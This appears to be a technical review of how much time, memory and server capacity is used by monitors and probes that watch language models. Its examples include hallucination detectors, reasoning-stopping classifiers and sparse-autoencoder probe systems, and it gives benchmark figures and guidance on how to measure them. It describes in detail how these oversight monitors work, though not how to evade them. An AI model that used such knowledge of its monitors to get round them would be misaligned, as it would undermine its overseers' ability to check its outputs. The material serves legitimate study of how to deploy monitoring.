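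*TRACES* lets readers compare an operation count, a timing of the monitor and a timing of the whole run. The system labels each paragraph of a model's reasoning and stops the model once it has moved from working out an answer to rechecking it. The labels come from BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters. Belkhiter and colleagues turned off early stopping to measure the overhead of monitoring alone, and ran three models on competition mathematics problems.

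| Monitored model | Estimate from parameter counts | Classifier's measured time ÷ generation time | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.38% | 1.51% | 11.1% |
| 14 billion parameters | 0.79% | 0.88% | 17.4% |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.34% | 0.40% | 9.2% |

The count predicts the classifier's time well, though partly by coincidence, because BERT reads each paragraph in one pass while the model writes it token by token. Both figures are far below the increase in total time. With the 14-billion-parameter model, an average answer took 22.4 seconds longer, and the classifier used only 1.1 of those seconds. Belkhiter and colleagues attribute the rest to halting generation for every check. Keeping the model running during the check might therefore remove most of the delay, whereas a faster classifier would save little time.

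All three models slowed down, but the exact amounts are uncertain because each model ran with only one random seed. The largest model's speed fell from 17.3 to 15.4 tokens per second, a drop smaller than the reported spread of 5.6 with the monitor attached. With early stopping turned on, the system saved more time than it added. At the mildest setting in the live tests, total time fell by 27 to 41% because the models wrote less.

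A monitor inside the decoding loop can add far more time. *LettucePrevent* (Beccard, 2026) describes detectors that check the most likely next tokens against a source document and make unsupported ones less likely before the model chooses. The simplest detector rejects numbers that don't appear in the document. It has no trained parameters, so the 2N formula would give it zero operations, but it added 0.53 to 0.73 seconds per answer, or 5 to 9%. It reduced unsupported numbers written as digits by 65 to 86%, but it also rejects numbers the model correctly calculated from the source, such as percentage changes.

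Beccard's neural detector has 68 million parameters, about 0.5% as many as Qwen2.5 14B, but it added 102% to that model's running time and 144% to Mistral 7B's. In both runs, the software skipped the detector when the model was confident about the next token. On Llama 2 7B, the chosen setting never skipped it, and the overhead was 742%. Beccard attributes the difference to the settings, since skipping confident steps saves time in much the same way as checking every k tokens. Only the Llama run had a statistically significant reduction in unsupported claims (27%).

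### Timing GPU work correctly

A simple timer can mismeasure a GPU operation because the CPU doesn't wait for the GPU to finish. *PyTorch Benchmark* warns that if the timer stops when the CPU has issued an operation, the GPU may still be working on it. An operation that takes 30 microseconds to launch and 10 milliseconds to run could appear to take 30 microseconds. A script can also overstate a monitor's time if it starts timing while the GPU is still finishing the model's step, because the measurement then includes the rest of that step.

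The remedy is to synchronise, or make the CPU wait for the GPU to finish, before starting the timer and again before stopping it. Another option is CUDA events, which PyTorch's *Event* documentation describes as markers for tracking a device's progress and measuring time accurately. The script places one event before the operation and one after it, synchronises, and reads the time between them. TU Berlin's *Profiling GPU Code* gives the precision of CUDA events as microseconds.

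Events work well for timing single parts of a monitor, such as a probe's kernels, but they miss CPU work outside the two markers. In *TRACES*, for example, events around the classifier would have missed most of the delay. Measuring the overhead on a whole answer requires an ordinary clock that runs from the request to the last token, with extra synchronisation only at the start and end. Synchronising after every step would slow generation by stopping the CPU from running ahead of the GPU.

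Timings should exclude the first few runs, because they include one-off work. Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company, lists several examples, including searching for the fastest version of an operation, loading kernels on first use and initially reserving GPU memory. Its example code runs ten untimed steps before ten timed ones. The monitored and unmonitored versions both need a warm-up, since the monitor has its own kernels to load. PyTorch's benchmarking tool handles warm-up and synchronisation automatically.

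GPUs also change their clock speed with temperature and power use, so a later run can be slower for reasons unrelated to the monitor. Speechmatics discusses fixing the clock speed to make results more consistent. This helps when comparing small pieces of code, but a final test should use the server's normal operating settings.

The order of the runs can also affect the timings. Khatri's baseline ran first, which may help explain why some monitored versions beat it. Alternating runs with and without the monitor keeps a gradual change in the machine from favouring one version. Both runs in a pair should use the same prompts and output length.

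Suppose ten such pairs show an average overhead of 2.7%. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0% to 3.4%. If the standard deviation is 7 points, it runs from about −2.3% to 7.7%, and the test can't show whether the monitor slows the model. Readers can't tell which case applies when a paper reports an average without its spread, as *Word Salad Chopper* does with its five-run averages.

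Variation in timing between answers needs to be reported separately, because repeating the measurements won't remove it. With Beccard's neural detector on Llama 2, answers took about 82 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds and a maximum of 251 seconds.

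## Timings on fixed sets of answers

Many researchers time monitors on a fixed set of answers. A model answers a list of questions once, and the researchers save its answers along with any probabilities or activations the monitors need. They then run every monitor on the same answers and divide its running time by the time the model took to generate them. If the claims in the answers are labeled true or false, the researchers can also compare each monitor's accuracy with its running time. But the monitors run after generation has finished, sometimes on another machine, so these timings don't measure how much the monitors would slow down a model that is still writing.

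### The MUCH benchmark

Dentan and colleagues built MUCH to compare methods that score individual claims. Four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each answered about 800 factual questions twice, in English, French, German and Spanish. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then labelled every claim as correct or incorrect, using passages from a relevant Wikipedia page. MUCH keeps only the answers for which the two labelling models agreed on every claim, which left 4,873 of the 6,448 answers, with 20,751 claims. Two people labelled 200 of these answers by hand and mostly agreed with these labels. The filter removes ambiguous claims, so the monitors would probably be less accurate on everyday answers.

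For each token, the dataset includes the model's scores for the 24 most likely candidates, so anyone can test a probability-based monitor without running the models again. The answers are short, averaging 24.5 tokens, because the models were told to be very concise.

### Splitting answers into claims

Before a monitor can score claims, something has to find them. The MUCH segmenter uses fixed rules and no language model:

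1. It splits the answer into words and punctuation marks.
2. It starts a new claim at each punctuation mark or stopword (a very common word such as "the", "in" or "was"). If several come in a row, only the first starts a claim.
3. It also starts a new claim after any word that ends in a full stop, because the word splitter leaves most full stops attached to the preceding word.
4. It goes through the language model's own tokens in order and closes the current claim when a token extends past the next boundary.

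The segmenter produces a list of token numbers for each claim. Its rules split "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" into "Marie Curie", "was born", "in Warsaw" and "and won two Nobel Prizes". A person would find two claims in this sentence, and nobody could check "was born" on its own. Across all the answers, the segmenter's claims average fewer than five tokens. These short claims work well for highlighting the doubtful part of a sentence, but a monitor that looks facts up in a database would need longer ones.

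The segmenter took 6 seconds to process all 4,873 answers, or about 1.2 milliseconds per answer. Dentan and colleagues report that this was 0.2% of generation time. They tested the segmenter only on the four languages in the dataset, which have similar punctuation and stopwords.

The usual alternative is to have a language model rewrite the answer as a list of claims. Dentan and colleagues, as noted earlier, estimate that this takes 100% of generation time or more. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, argue that a small model trained for the task could do it with negligible overhead, but neither paper timed this step.

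By a rough calculation, the added time falls between these two positions. The 800 texts in Shelmanov and colleagues' timing test contain 18,852 claims, or about 24 per text. At ten tokens per claim, the segmenter would write about 240 tokens per text. If the texts are also about that long and memory speed limits both models, a segmenter with a tenth of the monitored model's weights would add at least 10% to generation time. The real figure would probably be higher, because a model a tenth the size rarely runs ten times as fast.

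Rewriting also makes it harder to match each claim to the tokens it came from, and a monitor can't use those tokens' probabilities without that match. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* prompted a language model again for every claim to list the matching words. For one of its models, about 5% of claims couldn't be matched. The rule-based segmenter avoids this problem because it never changes the text.

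### How CCP and SAR work

The fastest methods in MUCH apply a formula to the saved probabilities. Token likelihood uses the probability of the chosen token, and token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the candidate tokens. Neither distinguishes uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about how to phrase it.

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to separate these cases with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. For each word, CCP takes the ten likeliest alternatives, puts each one in the word's place and compares the new text with the original. Its score for a word is

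CCP = probability of alternatives that entail the original ÷ probability of alternatives that entail or contradict it.

Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", with a probability of 50% for "Warsaw", 20% for "Paris" and 30% for "1867". "Paris" contradicts "Warsaw". "1867" is neutral, because a birth year doesn't contradict or support a birthplace, so CCP leaves it out. The score for "Warsaw" is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. Stopwords automatically score 1. CCP multiplies the scores of a claim's words and subtracts the product from 1, so a higher result means more doubt.

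A text with 100 other words needs about 1,000 comparisons, each requiring one pass through the NLI model. Both the original test and MUCH used a model with 350 million parameters.

*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023) introduces SAR, which gives more weight to the uncertainty of tokens that matter to the meaning. SAR measures how much a token matters by comparing the text with and without it. This takes one comparison per token, while CCP takes ten. The full method also generates several answers to the same question and treats an answer as more certain if the others agree with it. Dentan and colleagues adapted only the token weighting, so their version needs no extra answers.

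The table gives running times and accuracy on MUCH. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen false claim receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Method | Scoring time | Scoring and segmentation ÷ generation time | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | 8 s | 0.5% | 0.732 |
| Token entropy | 9 s | 0.5% | 0.737 |
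| SAR | 613 s | 22.4% | 0.746 |
| CCP | 3,410 s | 124% | 0.772 |

CCP is the most accurate, but it takes longer than generating the answers and improves ROC-AUC by only 0.035 over token entropy. SAR takes about a fifth of generation time and improves ROC-AUC by 0.009. Even CCP detects only 48% of false claims at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true ones, and 23.5% at a threshold where four out of five flagged claims are false.

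Dentan and colleagues conclude that future methods should aim for an overhead of a few percent, so that providers can monitor outputs in real time and at scale. They don't derive this target from a latency or hardware budget. They also ask researchers to report running time relative to generation, and they provide a script that estimates the generation time of their answers on other machines.

Dentan and colleagues' next method, kernel token contradiction, comes close to the target, with the 5.6% overhead mentioned earlier. It replaces the NLI model with a table of which tokens appear next to each other in Wikipedia. If two candidates have many of the same neighbours, as "499" and "699" do, they can probably fill the same place in a sentence but state different facts, so the method treats them as contradictory.

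On 698 hand-labelled answers, this method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.67 for token entropy and 0.69 for the best CCP setting. It did better than both on the most suspicious claims. Until a fifth of all false claims had been found, an average of 78% of the claims it flagged were false, compared with 69% for CCP and 70% for token entropy. However, Dentan and colleagues chose the method's settings using these same answers. On 4,673 machine-labelled answers that they hadn't used for tuning, this method and CCP both scored 94%.

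### Checking the MUCH figures

Some of the percentages in MUCH compare times from different machines. The language models, CCP and SAR ran on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, while segmentation and the scores that need little compute ran on a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip. The 22% and 124% therefore compare work on the same type of GPU, while the 0.2% for segmentation and the 0.5% totals compare work on different hardware.

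The generation time is also partly an estimate. Dentan and colleagues measured 4,540 seconds for all 6,448 answers. To estimate the time for the 4,873 they kept, they scaled this down by the number of answers and by the average number of claims in each:

4,540 × (4,873 ÷ 6,448) × (4.26 ÷ 5.30) ≈ 2,758 seconds.

The 124% figure is correct only if an answer with 20% fewer claims takes 20% less time. If every answer took equally long, the total would be 3,431 seconds and CCP's scoring would take 99% of generation time. The true figure probably lies between the two, so CCP is very slow in this test either way.

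Generation was also slow. Producing 6,448 answers averaging 24.5 tokens each took 4,540 seconds, or about 29 milliseconds per token (35 tokens per second). An A100 with 80 GB of memory can fetch the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in about 8 milliseconds, and two of the four models are smaller. Dentan and colleagues used Hugging Face's Transformers library rather than a serving engine, which would normally batch many users' requests.

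If a server generated the same answers 100 times faster, at about 3,500 tokens per second across all users, generation would take 27.6 seconds. If segmentation still took 6 seconds, that would be 22% of generation time instead of 0.2%, and segmentation plus token entropy would be 54%. These percentages are calculated, not measured. Users would not necessarily wait 22% longer, because segmentation would still take about 1.2 milliseconds per answer and the server could spread the work over several CPU cores while the GPU continued generating. But the operator would have to provide that CPU capacity, a need that is easy to overlook when segmentation takes only 0.2% of generation time.

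The CCP timings in MUCH also contain an anomaly. The NLI model receives a few tokens on either side of the word it is checking, and more tokens should take longer to process. But the run with three tokens on each side took 4,047 seconds, compared with 3,230 for five and 3,410 for eight. It also took longer than a run with the same context and 24 alternatives per token, which needs more than twice as many comparisons.

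In the later paper, Dentan and colleagues timed the same settings again and found the expected order, with the three-, five- and eight-token settings taking 88%, 103% and 114% of generation time. If the settings in MUCH had differed in the same proportions, the three-token run would have taken about 2,770 seconds. The actual run took 46% longer, probably because something else slowed the machine. Neither paper reports a spread for its timings, so a difference of ten or twenty percentage points between two settings may be random variation.

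The fastest method's timing changed the most between the two papers. Token entropy took 0.3% of generation time in MUCH and 2.8% in the later paper, about nine times as much, although the formula is the same. The later paper tested 16 models instead of four, and the averaging method may have contributed to the difference. Suppose one answer takes 10 seconds to generate, another takes 0.1 seconds, and scoring takes 0.01 seconds for each. Dividing total scoring time by total generation time gives 0.2%, but averaging the two ratios gives about 5%. The later paper reports an average over samples, models and languages, which could mean either calculation.

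### Uncertainty heads

Shelmanov and colleagues trained uncertainty heads, small networks that use signals from inside the monitored model to estimate whether a claim is false. An uncertainty head's main input is attention weights, which determine how much a token draws on each earlier token. Each attention head (unrelated to the uncertainty head) produces its own weights.

The uncertainty head for Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, reads the attention weights from each token to the two tokens before it. With 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, that makes 2,048 numbers per token. The uncertainty head appends the probabilities of the most likely candidate tokens, compresses the combined list and marks which tokens belong to the claim. A two-layer transformer, a much smaller network of the same kind as the language model, then processes the marked sequence. The uncertainty head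 averages the results over the claim's tokens and converts the average into a score. Because the marks differ for each claim, a text with 24 claims needs 24 passes through the small transformer, but these passes can run as a batch.

The uncertainty head was trained on 3,300 biographies containing 57,671 claims, which GPT-4o had extracted and labelled. On new biographies, its PR-AUC (the share of flagged claims that are false, averaged across all possible thresholds) was 0.66, compared with 0.50 for CCP and 0.42 for average token entropy. The head also beat CCP in seven other domains, including films, cities and historical events.

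Shelmanov and colleagues measured overhead by timing Mistral 7B on the 800 texts, including generation and scoring but not claim extraction. They report each method's extra time relative to the fastest method, which only multiplies the probabilities of a claim's tokens.

| Method | What it uses | Overhead | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Probabilities | 0.2% | None reported |
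| SAPLMA | Activations | 4.7% | 4 MB |
| Uncertainty head | Attention weights and probabilities | 4.9% | 40 MB |
| Lookback Lens | Attention weights | 5.5% | Under 1 MB |
| CCP | Probabilities and an NLI model | 8.6% | 1,546 MB |

SAPLMA, a three-layer probe, has almost the same overhead as the uncertainty head, though its parameters take up a tenth as much memory. Lookback Lens, a simple linear classifier, takes longer than either. Most of the overhead therefore seems to come from something the three methods share, such as saving and moving the model's internal data, so a smaller network would save little time.

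*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an overhead of 0.04% for SAPLMA, less than a hundredth of the 4.7%. That test used Llama 3.1 8B on H100 GPUs, and the unmonitored model took 2.1 seconds per batch, so the probe added less than a millisecond. That is plausible for the probe's own calculations if the activations are already available. The difference between the two figures may depend mostly on whether the timing includes extracting the activations from the model.

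The same question matters even more for attention weights. Standard attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens and stores the result in GPU memory. FlashAttention, a faster implementation that many systems now use, computes the weights in small blocks and discards them, so a monitor can't retrieve them afterwards, as Dentan and colleagues point out. They generated their answers with FlashAttention, so they left FOCUS, an attention-based detector, out of MUCH.

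An operator who uses FlashAttention might therefore have to switch to slower attention to run an uncertainty head. The 4.9% includes the time lost in that switch only if the baseline used FlashAttention, and Shelmanov and colleagues don't report which implementation it used. The gap between SAPLMA, which doesn't need attention weights, and the uncertainty head, which does, is small, so either returning the weights took little time or every run returned them. Timing the unmonitored model with FlashAttention would show which.

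This problem may be avoidable, because the uncertainty head for Mistral uses only two weights per attention head at each token. An engine could in principle recompute those two and leave FlashAttention on for everything else, but Shelmanov and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why CCP costs 8.6% in one test and 124% in another

Shelmanov et al. and Dentan et al. both used ten alternatives per word and monitored models of similar size, but their overheads for CCP differ by a factor of 14. The lower overhead matches the 8% increase (8.6% before rounding) that Fadeeva et al. reported in the original test, despite different GPUs and texts.

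Differences in what the two groups count explain almost none of the gap. Shelmanov and colleagues divide by the running time of the fastest method instead of generation time, but that method adds very little. They also leave out claim extraction, whereas Dentan and colleagues include their rule-based segmentation, which adds only 0.2 percentage points. In MUCH, the NLI model's comparisons alone took longer than generation.

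Fadeeva and colleagues report that their baseline took 18.5 seconds for 100 biographies and that CCP added 1.6 seconds, but these times are probably averages for one biography. If CCP needs 1,000 comparisons of 15 tokens each per biography, processing 100 biographies in 1.6 seconds would require about 650 trillion operations per second, more than twice the theoretical maximum of the two GPUs. The table derives the time per token for both tests by assuming that each biography had the maximum length of 256 tokens.

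| | Original test of CCP | MUCH |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Two V100 GPUs | A100 GPUs |
| Answer length | Up to 256 tokens | 24.5 tokens on average |
| Generation, per token | 72 ms | 29 ms |
| CCP, per token | 6 ms | 36 ms |
| CCP ÷ generation | 8.6% | 124% |

On these estimates, generation was 2.5 times slower in the original test and CCP was almost six times faster, which together produce the factor of 14. If the biographies were shorter than 256 tokens, both times per token in the original test would be higher, but their ratio would stay the same.

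Generation was slower because the V100 is an older GPU than the A100. It is surprising that CCP ran so much faster on the older GPUs, especially since Dentan and colleagues had to adapt the method in a way that usually makes it process more text in each comparison. Their claims are fragments such as "in Warsaw", which give an NLI model too little to judge, so they added eight tokens of context on each side. In the original method, the NLI model reads only the words of the claim up to the one it is checking.

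But the amount of text has a limited effect on running time. In the later paper, Dentan and colleagues timed settings that ranged from 10 alternatives with three tokens of context on each side to 24 alternatives with eight. The largest setting involves nearly six times as much text as the smallest, but it took only 1.85 times as long on the GPU and 3.3 times as long on a CPU, where arithmetic accounts for more of the running time. Most of the GPU time apparently went to overhead that barely grows with the text, such as launching kernels or waiting for the CPU to prepare the next comparisons.

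Batching is a likely explanation for the rest of the gap. A 256-token biography can supply more than 1,000 comparisons at once, even with stopwords excluded, and the NLI model can process them in a few large batches. A 24.5-token answer supplies at most 245, so if the software handles one answer at a time, the fixed overhead is spread over far fewer comparisons. Fadeeva and colleagues processed each biography as a single batch. Dentan and colleagues give no batch size for CCP, so this explanation is an inference. Running CCP on the MUCH answers one at a time and then in groups of 50 would test it.

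The two groups also disagree about smaller NLI models. Fadeeva and colleagues found that one with 22 million parameters was as accurate as the large one and reduced the overhead to 3%. Dentan and colleagues tried one they list at 70 million parameters, which still took at least 40% of generation time and lowered ROC-AUC from about 0.68 to 0.56.

Both models are versions of the same network, DeBERTa-v3-xsmall, and their parameter counts probably differ because only the larger count includes the vocabulary table. Accuracy may have dropped because Dentan and colleagues used a version whose name ends in "binary", which suggests that it distinguishes only two relations between texts, whereas CCP needs three. A small model that distinguishes all three might therefore do better on MUCH, but it would probably take about as long.

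The overhead on a different system probably won't be 8.6% or 124%. CCP may add relatively little time to long answers when the comparisons are well batched, but the 8.6% figure is also low because baseline generation was slow. At 6 milliseconds per token, CCP would add 60% to the generation time of a model that needs 10 milliseconds per token, unless better hardware also made the comparisons faster.

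### One check per answer

A monitor that judges the whole answer once needs neither segmentation nor repeated comparisons. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) describes QAOD, a probe that compares the model's activations at the last token of the question with those at the last token of the answer. In each layer, it removes the part of the answer's activation vector that points in the same direction as the question's. The remainder depends less on the question's topic, which helps the probe work on new topics. A small network then classifies the answer using the most informative numbers from 15 layers.

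On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, QAOD reached a ROC-AUC of 0.90 with Qwen3-14B, while SINdex, which compares ten sampled answers, reached 0.66. When Yao and colleagues trained the probe on general questions and tested it on biomedical ones, the best version scored 0.77.

Yao and colleagues report that detection takes 0.0126 seconds and generation about 0.64 seconds on an A100, a ratio of 2%. They used a batch size of 256 and describe the detection time as "per-query". If generation also took 0.64 seconds per query, a batch would take 164 seconds, which is implausibly long for short factual answers. Both figures may therefore be times for a whole batch. The ratio would still be 2%, but detection would take only about 0.05 milliseconds per answer.

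The ratio could be higher for a single user. If a lone answer took 0.2 seconds to generate and fixed overhead kept the probe's runtime at 12.6 milliseconds, the ratio would be 6%. It would be much lower for a long answer, because the probe runs only once. Yao and colleagues tested the probe only on complete answers, not on claims as they appear.

### Generating extra answers

Methods based on repeated sampling usually need the most computation. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 hallucination detectors and counts the extra model calls and tokens that each one needs. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over four sets of questions. The last column is the time needed to process up to 100 questions on one GPU, including preparing the data, any detector training, and scoring.

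| Detector | Extra calls per question | Extra tokens per question | Time for up to 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 0 | 0 | 4.5 s |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 3 | 10.9 s |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 68 | 173.9 s |
| Lexical similarity of five samples | 5 | 224 | 435.3 s |
| Semantic entropy of five samples | 5 | 224 | 443.8 s |
| SAR with five samples | 5 | 224 | 5.1 s |

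Lexical similarity compares the wording of the samples. Semantic entropy groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. The running times of the two methods differ by less than 10 seconds, so both spend almost all of their time generating the samples.

The 5.1 seconds for SAR is inconsistent with the other timings, because SAR uses the same five samples as the methods that take over 430 seconds. The test probably loaded samples that another detector had already generated and left out the time taken to generate them. With that time included, SAR would take about 440 seconds. SAR also has the highest average accuracy in this test, with a ROC-AUC of 0.85, so a reader who looked only at accuracy and time would think it was both the most accurate detector and one of the fastest, even though its token count shows that it uses a lot of compute.

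Token counts are also easier than timings to apply to another system. The sampling methods generated 224 extra tokens per question in about 4.3 seconds, or roughly 52 tokens per second, which suggests that the model generated the samples one after another. An engine with spare capacity could generate all five samples in parallel and finish much sooner.

The last column gives times rather than overhead ratios because Li, Fang and colleagues don't list how long the original answers took to generate. Generating five samples in sequence adds about 500% if each sample takes as long as the original answer. In the density-based study mentioned above, lexical similarity added 315% to the time of an unmonitored run on Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy added 350% and SAR added 700%. Comparing the wording takes little time, so 315% is a fair estimate of the overhead of sampling alone. SAR's further 385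 percentage points come mainly from its comparisons.

The overhead reported for "SAR" can therefore be 22% or 700%. The 22% in MUCH covers only the token weighting for one answer, while the 700% also includes generating and comparing several answers.

Some probes need samples only for training. For example, the semantic entropy probe learns to predict from a single answer's activations how much a set of samples would vary. *OpenHalDet* lists it with the same five extra calls as the sampling methods and a time of 452.9 seconds, but most of that time is spent preparing its training data, which is done only once. Once trained, the probe scores an answer in 0.87 milliseconds, not counting the time to extract the activations. To check a million answers, an operator would train the probe once, whereas semantic entropy would require generating five million extra answers.

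## Load tests in serving engines

A load test measures a monitor's effect on a busy server by sending many requests to a serving engine, first without the monitor and then with it. Because the monitor competes with other users' requests for computation and memory, the server may produce fewer tokens per second, run fewer requests at once, or keep a few users waiting much longer while the average delay hardly changes. Timing one request at a time misses much of this.

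### Designing a load test

Most load tests send requests as a Poisson process, in which requests arrive independently at a fixed average rate and sometimes bunch together. The tester raises the rate step by step until the server can't keep up, then repeats the series with the monitor attached. Comparing the two series shows how much the monitor lowers the maximum rate and how much delay it adds at each lower rate.

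In *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving*, a companion to the terminology draft mentioned earlier, Gaikwad (2026) tells testers to warm up the server with at least 100 requests or 10,000 output tokens, whichever is greater, and then hold each request rate for at least a minute. Gaikwad considers a server saturated if its queue keeps growing or if it completes less than 90% of the requests that arrive. Gaikwad also recommends running the same test with safety systems on and off to measure their overhead.

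The timing of requests in a load test shouldn't depend on how quickly the server responds. If the tester simulates a fixed number of users who each wait for an answer before sending another request, a slower server receives fewer requests and a long queue never forms. Such a test can measure maximum throughput, but it misses much of the waiting time.

How much waiting a monitor adds depends on how busy the server already is. In the simplest queueing model, a server handles one request at a time, arrivals and service times are both random, and the average wait is

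service time × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of capacity in use. Suppose a monitor reduces capacity by 10%. On a server at 20% load, the average wait rises from 0.25 to 0.29 service times. At 80% load, it doubles from 4 to 8. Language model servers process requests in batches, so these numbers don't apply to them directly, but their delays also rise steeply near saturation. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) warns that predictions based on Poisson arrivals are too optimistic for traffic that comes in bursts, especially near saturation.

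Industry benchmarks therefore combine a request rate with a latency limit. The server test in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) scores a system by the highest Poisson request rate it can sustain within the limit. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, MLCommons (2026) sets p99 limits of 3 seconds to the first token and 80 milliseconds per output token, or 2 seconds and 15 milliseconds for interactive use. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) defines a server's capacity as the highest rate that meets such limits. The monitor tests described below report throughput and latency separately, but not capacity in this sense.

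A slow baseline makes a monitor's overhead look small, and serving software can greatly change the baseline's speed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which batching requests raised throughput 27-fold over handling them one at a time, and switching to vLLM raised it another 20-fold. Khatri's Undercurrent library supports tests in vLLM on GPUs, but Khatri hasn't run them yet.

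### A thousand probes on one server

An operator may need many probes at once, such as one for each kind of misuse. Spanioli and David tested their GateWatch system by running up to 1,000 probes at once inside vLLM, with Gemma-2-9B on one A100 GPU.

Each GateWatch probe is a short logical rule about features from sparse autoencoders. A feature is "on" when its value exceeds a threshold. A rule can test whether a feature is on at the latest token, has been on at any token so far, or has been on at least twice. A spam rule might flag a message if an "offer" feature has been on anywhere and a "personal address" feature is off at the last token. It would flag "Get your free prize" but not "Thanks, John." The average rule uses 3.8 features and 3.5 logic gates.

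GateWatch saves most of its computation by never running a full autoencoder. A full encoder for one layer computes 16,384 features, which takes about 59 million multiplications per token. The features for an average GateWatch probe take about 14,000, and the system computes features shared by several probes only once. It computes the features as each layer runs, keeps one or two bits per feature and discards the activations. After the last layer, it looks up each probe's verdict in a small table. For six on-or-off inputs, the table needs 64 bits, one for each possible combination. All of this runs inside vLLM's CUDA graphs. For 1,000 probes, the system stores less than 1 KiB per request and at most 30 MiB of weights.

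Spanioli and David compared GateWatch with logistic regression (a weighted sum of activations), small neural networks, and conventional sparse-autoencoder probes. The probes read activations from layer 20 at the last token, all 42 layers at the last token, or all layers at all tokens. One test processed a fixed set of requests as fast as possible. Another sent Poisson traffic at 2 to 32 requests per second, each with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer. The table compares servers running 1,000 probes with the unmonitored server, which saturated at 11.2 requests per second.

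| Probes | Access | Throughput kept | Maximum request rate kept | Rise in p99 time per output token at 8 requests/s | KV-cache capacity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Layer 20, last token | 98.1% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| GateWatch | All layers and tokens | 97.1% | 98.3% | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| Logistic regression | All layers and tokens | 95.8% | 97.4% | 8.4% | 99.3% |
| Neural networks | All layers and tokens | 81.3% | 81.0% | 23.7% | 68.5% |
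| Sparse autoencoder | All layers and tokens | 66.1% | 73.6% | 95.5% | 72.2% |

When the probes could read only one layer and one token, every kind kept at least 95.8% of throughput. The kinds differed widely only when they read more of the model. GateWatch kept 97 to 98% of throughput at all three levels of access.

The p99 figures depend heavily on the chosen request rate. Eight requests per second is 71% of the unmonitored server's maximum, but the server with autoencoder probes saturates at about 8.2, so it was running at 97% of its maximum. The neural-network server was at 88%. At 4 requests per second, every server would have been well below its maximum, and the gaps would probably have been much smaller.

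Small differences in p99 may also be noise. Spanioli and David tested two implementations of logistic regression that read all layers at the last token. The one with the higher throughput and maximum request rate also had the larger p99 increase, 10.3% compared with 4.5%. The gap, about six percentage points, is as large as GateWatch's entire increase.

GateWatch is less accurate than simpler probes. Across 24 classification tasks, it averaged 80.5%, compared with 81.7% for a full autoencoder probe and 83.8% for logistic regression, although both read only layer 20 at the last token. GateWatch averaged 74.0% when limited to the same layer and token. Logistic regression on one layer is therefore more accurate and, as the table shows, adds no more runtime overhead, but GateWatch has the advantage of rules that people can read.

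It also did worst on tasks that matter for detecting false claims. On 11 tasks about relationships between statements or ideas, such as question answering, it trailed the autoencoder probe by an average of 5.6 percentage points. On a truthfulness task with only 99 test examples, it scored 72.7%, compared with 86.9% for the autoencoder probe.

Only 48 of the GateWatch probes in the load test were trained. Spanioli and David created the rest by copying the structure of these probes and substituting other features. For the competing probes, they used random weights at every layer except layer 20. This shouldn't affect the timings, since the arithmetic is the same for any weights, but the accuracy of the slow probes with full access is unknown.

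The results also come from one GPU, one model and one request length. Agrawal and colleagues report that in a set of Microsoft Azure traffic, the median conversation request had a 928-token prompt and a 41-token answer, and the median coding request had a 1,928-token prompt and an 8-token answer. Probes that read every prompt token could have a different overhead on such traffic, where most tokens are in the prompt.

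### Memory as a cost

A probe that averages activations over a whole text can use much more memory than its weights do. For Gemma's 42 layers, the running averages need 588 KiB per request. A logistic regression probe can avoid storing them, because averaging its weighted sums gives the same result as applying the weights to the averaged activations. The server can instead keep one running sum per probe, which takes 3.9 KiB for 1,000 probes.

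When Spanioli and David made this change and stopped holding every layer's activations until the end of each step, throughput rose from 85.1% to 95.8% of the unmonitored server's, and KV-cache capacity rose from 76.5% to 99.3%. Most of the recovered memory had probably held temporary copies of activations, since the running averages for 256 simultaneous requests take up only 147 MiB. A poor implementation can therefore account for most of a probe's measured overhead.

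In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) separate the slowdown caused by memory use from the slowdown caused by computation. They ran sparse autoencoders alongside Llama 3.1 70B on four A100 GPUs and turned them off in two stages. Stopping the computation raised the rate of completed requests by 12%. Returning the autoencoders' memory, 11.5 GB on each GPU, to the KV cache raised it by another 20%.

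The cache formula from the first section predicts the size of this effect. The model needs 320 KiB per token, or 80 KiB on each of the four GPUs, so 11.5 GB holds about 140,000 tokens. The test requests had 6,000-token prompts and 6,000-token answers, so each held about 9,000 tokens on average while it was generating. The freed memory could therefore hold about 15 more requests, and the number running at once did rise from 35 to about 50.

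Blum and colleagues chose long requests to put pressure on the cache. With short requests, the GPU may run out of arithmetic capacity before it runs out of memory, and the same 11.5 GB would matter less. An operator can load a large monitor only when needed, but loading it disrupts other users if the cache is full. When the autoencoders were turned back on, the server had to interrupt 15 running requests to make room.

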